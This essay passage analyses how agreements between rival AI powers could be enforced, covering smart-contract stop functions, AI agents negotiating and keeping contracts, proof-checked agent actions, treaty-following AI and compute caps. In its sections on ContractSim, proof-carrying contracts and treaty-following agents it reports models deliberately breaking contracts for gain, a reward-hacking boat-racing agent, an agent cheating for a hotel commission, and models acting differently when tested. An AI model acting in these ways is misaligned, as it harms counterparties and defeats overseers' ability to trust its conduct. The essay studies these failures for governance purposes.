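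These cases therefore help show how much damage an unforeseen event can do under a rigid contract. Estimating how likely such an event is would also require a count of all the contracts that ran without trouble.

The selection also works in the other direction, because a list of famous interventions leaves out many losses that victims had to accept. People have less to argue about when nobody can intervene. The list may also leave out smaller mistakes by people who can intervene. Travers Smith warns that they could trace stolen coins to the wrong address and take an innocent person's money.

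### A legal duty to include a stop function

Since 12 September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required some smart contracts to have an off switch. Article 36 covers smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data, such as one a manufacturer might use to give a repair company access to readings from its machines. The seller of an application that uses such a contract must make sure that the contract allows "safe termination and interruption". If there is no seller, the duty falls on the business that deploys the contract for others.

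There must be a way to stop further transactions, and the contract must include functions that can reset or halt it. It must also resist errors and tampering, restrict access, and match the agreement it carries out. If someone shuts it down, it must be possible to keep its code and a record of what it did. The seller has to check all this and sign a declaration that the contract complies.

Article 36 doesn't seem to cover any of the cases above, including those that happened after it began to apply. The blockchain programs moved money and tokens rather than carrying out agreements to share data, and Malawi's policy wasn't a smart contract. Article 36 also requires a stop function but doesn't specify who should be able to use it or for what reasons, which is what people argued about on Arbitrum. A stop function could have halted MakerDAO's auctions, but the voters would still have had to decide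 who should bear the loss.

In November 2025, two months after Article 36 began to apply, the European Commission proposed deleting it as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The deletion can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approve it.

Courts can also order people to use whatever control they already have. In February 2022, thieves took about $320 million from Wormhole, and some of it later turned up in Oasis, an application run by a company named Oazo. The English High Court ordered Oazo to use a known weakness in its own code to retrieve the assets, according to Travers Smith. In another case, a company that had lost access to its bitcoins sued Bitcoin's developers to make them restore that access. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim to go forward, and Travers Smith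 thinks the answer in such cases ultimately depends on how much control the developers have.

This gives developers who want to avoid lawsuits a reason to give up any power to intervene, while Article 36 requires them to build that power in.

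## Can AI agents write, interpret and keep agreements without human help?

In all these disputes, people had to decide what to do about an event that a program or a model had handled badly. AI agents might take over much of that work. An agent could think of more contingencies than a tired negotiator, interpret a vague clause when an unclear case comes up, or prove that its next action complies with the agreement. If agents did all this well, rigid enforcement would be much less of a problem.

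But an agent's instructions also have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that telling a machine what to pursue is an incomplete-contracting problem. Developers train some AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Ideally it would give the right score in every situation, just as a complete contract would give the right instruction for every event. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle and hit the same targets for points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such mistakes largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers can't think of everything, being thorough takes time and effort, and some of what people value is hard to turn into a score.

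They give the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across an empty room. One day there is a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because she knows that law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job. A general rule such as "change as little as possible" wouldn't replace this knowledge. If the boxes held urgent medical equipment, most people would want her to break the vase if she had to.

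Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems must be able to consult these outside norms. Modern language models have learned a lot about them and would probably avoid breaking the vase. But rival governments share fewer customs than a worker and her employer, so even a well-informed agent may find no implied term that both governments would accept.

More detailed terms can also make an agreement worse. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. A cap on training runs might similarly lead a country's researchers to use computing power in ways the cap doesn't measure. An AI that drafted a clause for everything it could measure might therefore make an agreement worse.

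### Negotiating under uncertainty

Language models at least make contracts easier to draft, which should make them fuller, though never complete. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* with ContractSim, a simulation in which AI agents negotiate and carry out supply contracts. In the main version, a customer with $200 wants pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer, who has to buy mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. Six payment weeks alternate with five production weeks.

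In the easiest environments, prices are fixed and every order arrives in full. In the hardest, mozzarella costs either $1 or $3 with equal probability, as little as half of an order may arrive, and up to two units of each ingredient may spoil. Only the caterer knows these odds.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated 162 times, covering every possible pairing, and reached agreement 159 times. In the four environments with little or no randomness, all nine pairings produced deals that on average benefited both sides. In the two most uncertain environments, only three of the nine pairings did so in one and seven in the other. A simple program that opened with a high demand and gradually lowered it negotiated better deals than the models, and its lead grew as uncertainty increased.

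None of the contracts included an optional contingency clause, such as one letting the caterer make up a shortfall the following week or replace one dish with others of equal value. When Sajja and colleagues added a warning about default to the prompts and suggested such clauses, the agents wrote them, but the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. The agents' failure was more basic than a lack of foresight, because the caterer already knew what could go wrong and how likely it was. Better models may well overcome this failure, but the problem of events that nobody has described to them would remain.

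### Keeping the deal

Sajja and colleagues tested separately whether the models kept their contracts. They used 180 contracts written for this test instead of the ones the agents had negotiated, and paired each model with programs, including one that complied for as long as the model did. When paired with that program, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

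The 90% was for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer. It typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived, and averaged 366 points, compared with 344 for a program that always paid a compliant caterer. Among the caterers, the rate ranged from 16% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 42% for Claude Opus 5. A program that tried to comply as a caterer failed in about 3% of games through bad luck.

Difficulty doesn't explain these breaches, because the models broke contracts that a careful caterer could fulfil 95% of the time about as often as contracts that one could fulfil only 55% of the time. According to a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, about 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' were deliberate.

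The models had been told only to maximise their own utility, and the game had no court and no future business to lose. A selfish person might have done the same. When the models were told not to break a contract first, or warned that a breach could lose them future contracts, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But with both kinds of guidance, customers earned only about as much as the compliant program, and caterers earned much less.

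So whether a model kept its promises depended heavily on a sentence or two in its instructions. A government would find it hard to rely on another government's agents without knowing their instructions.

ContractSim also barred the parties from renegotiating, or even talking, after they signed the contract. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered food until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of the ingredients, and then stopped. A human caterer would probably have phoned the customer to ask for a better price, so some of the caterers' breaches may have been a crude substitute for renegotiation. A customer who withholds the last payment after receiving all the food has no such excuse, and a program holding that payment in escrow would easily have prevented this breach.

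### Code or an AI judge?

Escrow is harder to use when people disagree about what they promised. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared coded contracts with ones written in ordinary language and read by an AI judge. It used CT-Bench, a game in which two players cross a four-by-four board. Entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color, but one player starts with no blue chips and the other with no red ones. A player who reaches the far corner earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over.

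In the main version, players can't swap chips directly. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but can break those promises. They can also negotiate a contract before the game starts. A coded contract lists particular squares, and a program transfers the chip when a player moves to one of them. With a natural-language contract, a judge model rereads the whole negotiation at each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move.

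On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players finished in 79% of games with a coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a natural-language contract.

The judge doesn't seem to have caused the poor result. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among the 1,155 moves it approved. The contracts weren't worse either, since both kinds covered about 2.6 of the four squares that the players needed between them in each game. The players still had to make further deals during play. They proposed 3.0 of these deals per game and accepted 1.4 with a coded contract, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with a natural-language contract. When players declined a deal, they cited their contract 74% of the time in the coded version and 94% in the natural-language version. They apparently thought the earlier conversation had settled more than it had.

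An incomplete agreement can be worse than none if the parties mistake it for a complete one. In a version where players could swap chips on the spot, they earned 93% of the maximum joint score on these boards without a contract, but only 64% with a natural-language contract.

Coded contracts helped most when the partner was unreliable. Qwen-3-30B, a small model, broke all 31 of its promises in games where GPT-4.1 moved first against it. In those games, GPT-4.1 scored nothing without a contract and averaged 54 points with a coded one.

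The six models in the study all date from 2025, and several were small even then, so current models may not make the same mistake about what their contracts cover. A more serious limitation is that both players can see every square on the board before they sign, and the squares never change, so a contract can cover everything. If a red square turned blue halfway through the game, the coded contract would still hand over a red chip, which would be useless there, while a judge could consider what the players had intended. CT-Bench doesn't test this, and Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that coded contracts may do less well in more volatile settings.

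### A proof before every action

Code can also cover more than transfers of chips or money. In October 2026, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, proposed a system in which an agent must prove that each action complies before it can take it. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, so the contract sets these limits:

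- The agent can commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It can send the passport only to the consulate.
- It can book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so when the two sides sign, they choose an AI model and a prompt and agree to treat the model's ratings as the truth.

The agency's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee and controls everything the agent can do in the outside world. With each request, the agent submits a mathematical proof that the limits will still hold. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if it is correct. Checking is easy even when the proof is hard to find.

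The proof has to cover every result the action might have. The contract includes a model of each tool, which states what can follow from using it. If s is the present situation, the agent must prove that

for every situation s′ that could follow from s, the limits hold in s′.

The agent must do this for every s that fits what it can see, since some facts may be hidden from it. Suppose it has committed €900 and wants a €1,000 room that may carry a fee of up to €50. The total can't exceed €1,950, so a proof exists. If the room cost €1,100, the total could reach €2,050 and there would be no proof, even if the hotel usually waived the fee.

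Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that tries to cheat. It first requests a room at the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the request because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded answer, so it books a hotel rated 8 instead. When an email later tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, the Airlock blocks that too. It blocks both actions because their proofs are wrong, without detecting the commission or the scam. Once the agent can prove that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the fee, and the family can't withhold it.

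The central result is that the limits hold at every moment for any agent, even a malicious one. This is a much stronger guarantee than a prompt can give, since the models in ContractSim still broke some contracts after being told not to. The guarantee holds only if the tool descriptions allow for everything that can happen, the records match the world, and the agent has no other way to act. A booking record, for instance, might mean that a hotel once confirmed a room or that it is still holding one. If the parties rely on the second meaning, a cancellation can make the record false.

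The proofs also can't show that the contract requires the right things. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine one that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. The agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. If the contract treated those bookings as completion, the agency would also collect its fee, because the family gave up its power to object when it signed.

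Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and search for results that comply with them but that nobody wants. Such an agent could show the family, before they signed, that the clauses allowed a flight to one city and a hotel in another. This seems a good way to catch mistakes that people will recognise when they see them. It helps less with kinds of events that neither the people nor their agents have imagined.

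An AI judge chosen at signing could make the contract more flexible, but people can learn to influence it. A hotel, for example, could write its description to get a favorable ruling. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the judge on misleading examples and limiting repeated requests. In the malware case, the two powers could have appointed such a judge to decide which training runs were defensive. But if both governments had copies of the model and its prompt, each could privately test thousands of descriptions of a forbidden run until the model approved one. The judge would also stay as it was at signing, even as circumstances changed.

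### Agents that read the treaty

The agents in *Treaty-Following AI* would interpret their obligations instead of executing fixed code. The proposal responds to a problem like the one in ContractSim, where agents broke promises because they gained by it. An agent that serves its government but isn't constrained by the law might violate a treaty without being told to. The other side couldn't easily tell whether the government had ordered the violation, and would probably assume it had.

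Before accepting a goal or taking an action, a treaty-following agent would look for provisions that might forbid it and consider what they could plausibly mean. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the probability that the action would breach the treaty, and refuse if that probability exceeded an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty could define.

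That limit would need to be set carefully, because agents can act so often. Suppose it were 2%, and a country's agents took 10,000 actions a year, each with exactly a 2% chance of being a breach. They would commit about 200 breaches a year even if they estimated those chances perfectly.

Interpretation should help most with gaps and vague terms. A chip that caps training runs would let a country use its existing models as research assistants, but an agent asked to organise that research could consider whether the research defeated the treaty's purpose. Interpretation helps less when a term is clear but wrong. In the malware case, a faithful agent would refuse to train the defensive model. If it made an exception, assuming both governments would want one, it would be using discretion that the other government might not have meant to give it.

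AI systems are fairly good at legal argument. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the Jessup international law competition, and judges gave them average to superior scores. The judges praised the briefs' organisation and clarity but found their substantive analysis weak.

*Treaty-Following AI* also acknowledges that a model's stated reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. But the models didn't follow that method themselves, and relied on sources such as reports by non-profits. A rival that read an agent's explanation for approving an action therefore couldn't be sure it was the real reason.

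Small changes in a prompt can also change a model's legal conclusions, and models tend to give users the answers they want. The company or government that trains a model can bias its interpretations. Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so an agent might follow a treaty during an inspection and break it later.

Errors in legal research will probably become rarer as models improve, but bias and deception may not, because a more capable model could also be better at hiding them. The parties could publish the treaty text and the agents' instructions, but each would still have to verify that the other was using them. A state might also send forbidden work to agents in a department that the treaty didn't cover.

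A program that checks proofs avoids most of these objections because it doesn't rely on the agent's judgment, but that also means it can't use that judgment when a clause turns out to be wrong. Treaty-following agents could use their judgment in such cases, but rival powers would then need a way to settle the agents' disagreements. An arbitral body could do this, though the powers would have to agree on who sits on it and what it may decide.

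## Does fast AI progress favour binding terms or flexible ones?

An arbitral body might need months to settle a dispute between two AI powers, and by then one of them could be much stronger than when they signed the agreement. Fast progress therefore makes it risky to leave terms open, because the stronger side can reopen them. Fixing them in advance is also risky, because the technology they describe may be out of date within a year, though the two risks mostly affect different terms.

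### When the stronger side reopens the deal

The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 how a shift in power can start a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose a declining state and a rising state share a territory that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. If they fight, each loses 5 and the winner keeps all the income from then on. The declining state would win with 70% probability this year but only 20% next year. Fighting now is worth

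0.7 × 200 − 5 = 135

to the declining state and 0.3 × 200 − 5 = 55 to the rising one. Both would do better by splitting the income 70/30 in both years, which gives them 140 and 60.

But next year the rising state could expect 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 from fighting, so it will no longer settle for 30. That leaves at most 25 for the declining state. Even if the rising state handed over all of this year's income, the declining state would get no more than 125 in total, so it attacks now. The war happens because the rising state can't commit to accepting 30 once it is stronger, not because either side has misjudged anything. If a machine could hold both states to the 70/30 split, they would have no reason to fight.

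The speed of the shift matters. If the declining state's chance of winning had fallen only to 66%, fighting next year would be worth 29 to the rising state, less than the 30 it gets from the original split. The split would then hold without a machine to enforce it.

AI could push such a shift much further. In Forethought's example of a race for 10,000 units, with resources valued by their logarithm, an even split looks excellent to both sides while their chances are equal, but not once one of them is far ahead. If the leader's chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 10^(4p) units for certain to the leader and 10^(4(1−p)) to the follower:

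| Leader's chance | Leader accepts nothing below | Follower accepts nothing below | Left to bargain over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The leader stops accepting an even split when its chance of winning passes about 92%. So if the two powers sign at even odds and either can leave freely, the agreement lasts only until one of them gets that far ahead. At 99%, the leader wants at least 91% of everything.

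Forethought also proves that the amount left to bargain over shrinks on average as time passes, whatever the starting odds. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance today, and news next year will move it to either 99% or 61%, with equal probability. Today there are about 8,410 units to bargain over. Next year there will be either 879 or 9,688, an average of about 5,280.

The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides always split the surplus evenly, a deal today gives the leader about 5,800 units, while waiting is worth about 7,000. But waiting is worth only about 1,470 to the follower, so the follower could offer the leader 7,500 now and keep 2,500, and both would gain. The follower should make this offer only if the deal will bind, because if the leader's chance of winning later rises to 99%, the leader would rather race than keep 7,500.

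Repeated dealings might help enforce an agreement without a machine. Forethought describes an agreement in which both sides grow at the same pace and answer small breaches with small retaliation. Such an agreement can hold if each side can see what the other has, both care enough about the future, and no single breach can be decisive. Fast AI progress threatens the last condition, because one secret advance might decide the contest.

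Leskelä's essay *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds that a record of keeping promises is weak evidence when the stakes keep rising. A party that plans to cheat when the stakes are high will still keep its promises while they are low.

### The race before renewal

The parties could bind themselves for a fixed period and then negotiate again. Forethought suggests that a first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

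But whoever is stronger on renewal day gets better terms. In the example above, two powers with even odds would each get 5,000 units from a new deal. If one had raised its chance to 90%, it would get about 7,000 and its rival about 3,000. Each therefore has a reason to spend the last years of the old deal getting ahead, if only because the other probably will. Once both expect a race in the final year, they have a reason to prepare for it the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement can break down before it expires.

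*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) raises a similar problem for caps on AI training. Developers who expect a cap to lapse can prepare in the meantime for a burst of training once it does. Anyone who wants to influence the renewal decision can also organise around its date.

A longer-lasting contract postpones the race but also keeps the old terms in force for longer. A rule that the old shares continue if talks fail would remove much of the reward for racing, but it would also make the shares nearly permanent. So the parties can't get the full benefit of a binding split if they plan to renegotiate it.

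### Stronger promises and stronger threats

A state that can make a promise it can't take back can also make a threat it can't take back. Leskelä surveys the ways in which advanced AI systems might commit themselves, and finds a serious weakness in each:

| Approach | Why others might believe the promise | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparent design | They can read the system's program and see what it will do | Current AI systems are opaque, and a system could arrange a way to cheat before the inspection |
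| Central arbitrator | A much more capable system, which the parties build together, checks their intentions | It may cost more than the deals are worth |
| Networks of trust | Two systems that can't assess each other rely on a third that both trust | It depends on which systems happen to understand one another |
| Automatic devices | A simple mechanism responds to a simple trigger | It can't adapt, may misfire, and can't represent complicated deals |
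| Delegation | An agent with different incentives acts for the party | Others still have to verify those incentives |
| Repetition | A cheater loses future deals | A cheater who wins outright may not need any |

Most of these approaches suit promises better than threats, because the other side has to help verify them. Leskelä points out that a kidnapper can't get a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Similarly, a government can decline to send inspectors if it hears that its rival wants to demonstrate a new threat.

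Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats even though they can't represent a complicated trade. This is a problem for programmed sanctions, because a device that punishes a rival for breaking an agreement could, with a different trigger, punish it for refusing to hand over more than its share. If each side installs a device that attacks unless its owner receives 60% of future resources, no division can satisfy both. Fast progress makes this worse, since each side will want to commit before the other and will have less time to test its device.

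Devices can also misfire. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as weather anomalies have led to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. Suppose a system checks a country's data centres every hour and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. Over the 8,760 checks in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 58%. A false alarm is a nuisance if people review it, but if a machine retaliates within seconds, the rival's machine may classify the retaliation as an unprovoked breach and respond in turn.

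However, a slow response becomes more dangerous as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two powers that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing, with computing power doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but only 5.74 months if it resumed after two years.

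With less time to respond, each power needs more monitoring to deter the other from cheating, and neither will accept monitoring costs greater than its gain from the pause. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds the gain once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9. After that, they can no longer sustain a voluntary pause, although neither has cheated and the agreement's text hasn't changed.

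Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, which under Gan's assumptions would need much better terms than these.

Gan's numbers come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs, so the exact month doesn't mean much. But the model suggests that a faster response would help, which is an argument for automating at least some of it. It also suggests that a level of monitoring fixed at signing will soon be too low.

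### Numbers that go out of date

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the "time horizon" of AI was doubling about every 3.6 months. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, it grows by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

in a year and about 1,000 in three years. Public models had reached up to 27 hours. If negotiators wrote a clause that month about AI systems able to do a day's work alone, a year later it would apply to systems able to do nearly seven working weeks of it. An agreement that limited training would presumably slow this trend, but the negotiations might take a year too.

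Limits on computing power have a similar problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The team would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. The treaty therefore limits the number of operations used in training, which is easier to measure.

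The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁴ operations today. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches 10²² after log(100)/log(r) years:

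| Yearly improvement | Time until 10²² operations are enough |
| --- | --- |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

After that, anybody with sixteen chips could train the dangerous model in about a week without asking permission.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry more about such jumps than about steady progress because jumps might come with little warning.

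Microsoft's AI chief recently told staff that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026). A cap on computing power just low enough to block OpenAI's model would have allowed Microsoft's better one.

Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they can give an existing model more computing power when it answers, train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or fine-tune a model for a new purpose, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. For reasons like these, Finke assumes that a cap on the computing power used for training wouldn't pause AI progress by itself, even if the cap were lower than what developers commonly use.

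Experts disagree on where to cap training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a strict cap. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷. The highest cap is 1,000 times the lowest, a gap equal to about six years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year, or less than two years at a factor of 60. Supporters of a treaty that permanently fixed any of these caps should therefore expect the number to become wrong.

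### How MIRI's draft revises its thresholds

Scher and colleagues propose banning research that would make frontier models more capable or more efficient to train, so that their thresholds go out of date more slowly. Training runs above 10²² operations may use only methods from an approved list. These rules could help a lot if they worked, but a few people working on an algorithm would be harder for governments to detect than a large data centre.

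The draft therefore also lets officials change the numbers:

1. A technical body tests models that countries have trained within the limits, to learn how much capability a given amount of computing power now buys.
2. The body's Director-General proposes new thresholds, and can impose them at once if waiting would pose a security risk.
3. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.
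4. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, let a 15-member council approve new thresholds by majority vote. It was published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be more responsive if fewer parties have to consent to a change. That is plausible when both powers want the change, but when only one does, that power can no longer outvote the other with the help of smaller states.

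Suppose algorithms improve tenfold in a year, and the Director-General lowers the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ to compensate. A power that is doing well under the old cap vetoes the change, and within 30 days the cap is back at 10²⁴. Developers can now train models that would have needed 10²⁵ operations a year earlier, so the agreement gets looser whenever the two powers disagree.

They could reverse this by agreeing in advance that the cap will fall to a third each year unless both vote otherwise. But such a schedule is a kind of index, and it can go wrong as the one in Alcoa's contract with Essex did. If algorithms actually improved tenfold each year, after three years the cap would have fallen by a factor of 27 and the required operations by a factor of 1,000, leaving the cap about 37 times too loose. If the research ban had stopped progress, the schedule would have tightened the cap unnecessarily.

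The emergency power might also help in the malware case, because leaving hospitals exposed is a security risk. The Director-General could perhaps raise the cap at once, or authorise an exception for an activity that seems safe. But the rival government could veto either decision, so the victim would again depend on its rival's consent.

The draft provides for a review conference every three years. According to its commentary, this interval may need to be shorter because AI changes so quickly. At the rate METR measured, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold between conferences.

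### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI, whose partnership began in 2019, spent years under a contract that depended on how capable AI became. According to OpenAI's account of its structure, Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms covered only technology that came before artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its board would decide when the company had built AGI, and therefore when some of Microsoft's rights would end.

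This mattered less while AGI seemed far away. By October 2025 it seemed much closer, and the companies changed the process as part of a wider restructuring. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* recounts that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The companies announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models from after AGI. But OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, so a lot of money still depended on the definition.

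On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the terms of their relationship had not changed (Microsoft, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the history of the clause, quotes a passage from the statement confirming that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had reached it were also unchanged.

Two months later, in April, the companies changed the terms again. According to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence, now non-exclusive, through 2032 and no longer shares revenue with OpenAI.

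Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, as did the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026). The sums involved are large. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the year to June 2026.

The changes probably had other causes besides fast progress. OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit business and to sell its products through other cloud providers, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it. Still, OpenAI and Microsoft never found a definition of AGI that both could rely on, and instead stopped making the payments depend on it.

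If Microsoft and OpenAI had written the original clause as a program in 2019, the program would have needed a trigger. If the trigger had been a signed message from OpenAI's board, the board could have ended Microsoft's rights without convincing anyone that OpenAI had built AGI. It could also have used that threat to demand better terms, which would have been a hold-up.

A test score would have been easier for a program to check. In 2019, the companies might have chosen SuperGLUE, a set of language tests published that year to challenge the best models. A Microsoft model scored above the human baseline in January 2021. Nobody thought the model was AGI, but a program that used that baseline as its threshold would have treated it as AGI.

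If the program had waited for a decision by an expert panel, people would still have had to do the hard part. The code would only have stopped either company from delaying the consequences. And the code could have controlled only the money, because Microsoft was already running OpenAI's models on its own servers.

An automated clause wouldn't necessarily have trapped the companies, since both agreed to the changes in 2026. They could have signed an amendment or, if the program didn't accept one, cancelled out its payments with a side agreement.

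The new terms are much easier to automate, because they depend on a date, a percentage and a cap. But if OpenAI built AGI in 2027, it would still owe Microsoft a share of its revenue for years, although the cap limits the total. The companies could accept such terms more easily than rival states could, because Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and both can go to court.

### What to fix and what to leave open

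"Half of all future resources" still means half if AI makes those resources a thousand times larger. When one side pulls ahead, the temptation to reopen the split becomes much stronger, but the split still describes what the parties wanted just as well. Shares are therefore a good candidate for binding terms. So is a veto over changes to the shares, because the weaker side needs it most after it has fallen behind, when it could no longer bargain for one.

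Caps on training operations, monitoring levels, lists of approved methods and definitions of AGI all depend on technology that may soon change, so both sides can come to regret them at the same time. Fast progress therefore strengthens the case for binding the division of power while leaving technical measures easy to revise.

Binding terms and flexible ones are hard to separate completely, because even a fixed share has to be measured in some unit. If two powers agree to hold equal numbers of chips, and one of them then designs chips that are four times as fast, it will have more computing power with the same number of chips. They could count operations instead, but then the side with better algorithms would get more from each one. Somebody has to update the unit, and whoever does so can shift the balance.

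Other technical decisions also favour one side. Lowering a cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations hurts a country with inefficient algorithms more than one with efficient ones. A rising power could therefore try to reopen the deal through the technical body, without mentioning the shares. This is a good reason to give both sides a veto over technical changes, as MIRI's draft does, but either side could also use the veto to keep a limit that no longer works.

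The parties might do better to fix a result and leave the method open. For example, they could promise that neither side will be able to reach the leader's frozen level in less than seven months, and let technicians adjust the monitoring and the cap to keep it that way. This goal would still make sense after the number of chips had doubled several times. But a chip can't verify a catch-up time, because it is an estimate, and the two governments would probably dispute it.

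Fixing shares early is also risky because people may not understand what they are giving away. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Forethought suggests, as one safeguard, limiting the fraction of future resources that anyone can commit in an early deal. Two great powers could similarly bind themselves to a minimum share for each side and leave the rest to later bargaining. This would reduce both what each could gain from a race and what it could lose in a bad early bargain.

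## How can an agreement bind and still leave a way out?

Two powers that agree to guarantee each a minimum share will still come to regret some of their terms. They need an exit that a party will use in a real emergency but not to get a better deal. Economists and political scientists who have studied such exits mostly agree that they should be available, but that a party should lose something by using one.

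### What an exit should cost

Central banks offer a simple case. A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does will keep prices stable, but will do too little in a severe recession. In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government overrule such a banker at a cost to itself. It would leave the banker alone unless

L_rule(u) − L_override(u) > c,

where u is the size of a shock to the economy, L_rule(u) is the loss if the banker's policy stands, L_override(u) is the loss if the government sets the policy instead, and c is the fixed cost of overruling.

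Suppose the banker wants to offset 20% of any shock and the government wants to offset 50%. The extra loss from following the banker is the square of the gap between the amount the banker offsets and the amount the government prefers. The government overrides the banker only if this loss exceeds c, which is 4 here. After a shock of 5, the banker offsets 1 and the government would prefer 2.5. The extra loss is 1.5² = 2.25, so the government does nothing. After a shock of 20, the banker would choose 4 and the government 10, and the extra loss would be 6² = 36. The banker can prevent an override by offsetting 8, which reduces the extra loss to 2² = 4. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes this as a non-linear rule, under which the bank responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

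In this example the government never has to use its power, because the banker gives way first. A simple program wouldn't give way, so people would have to pay for an override in every severe shock.

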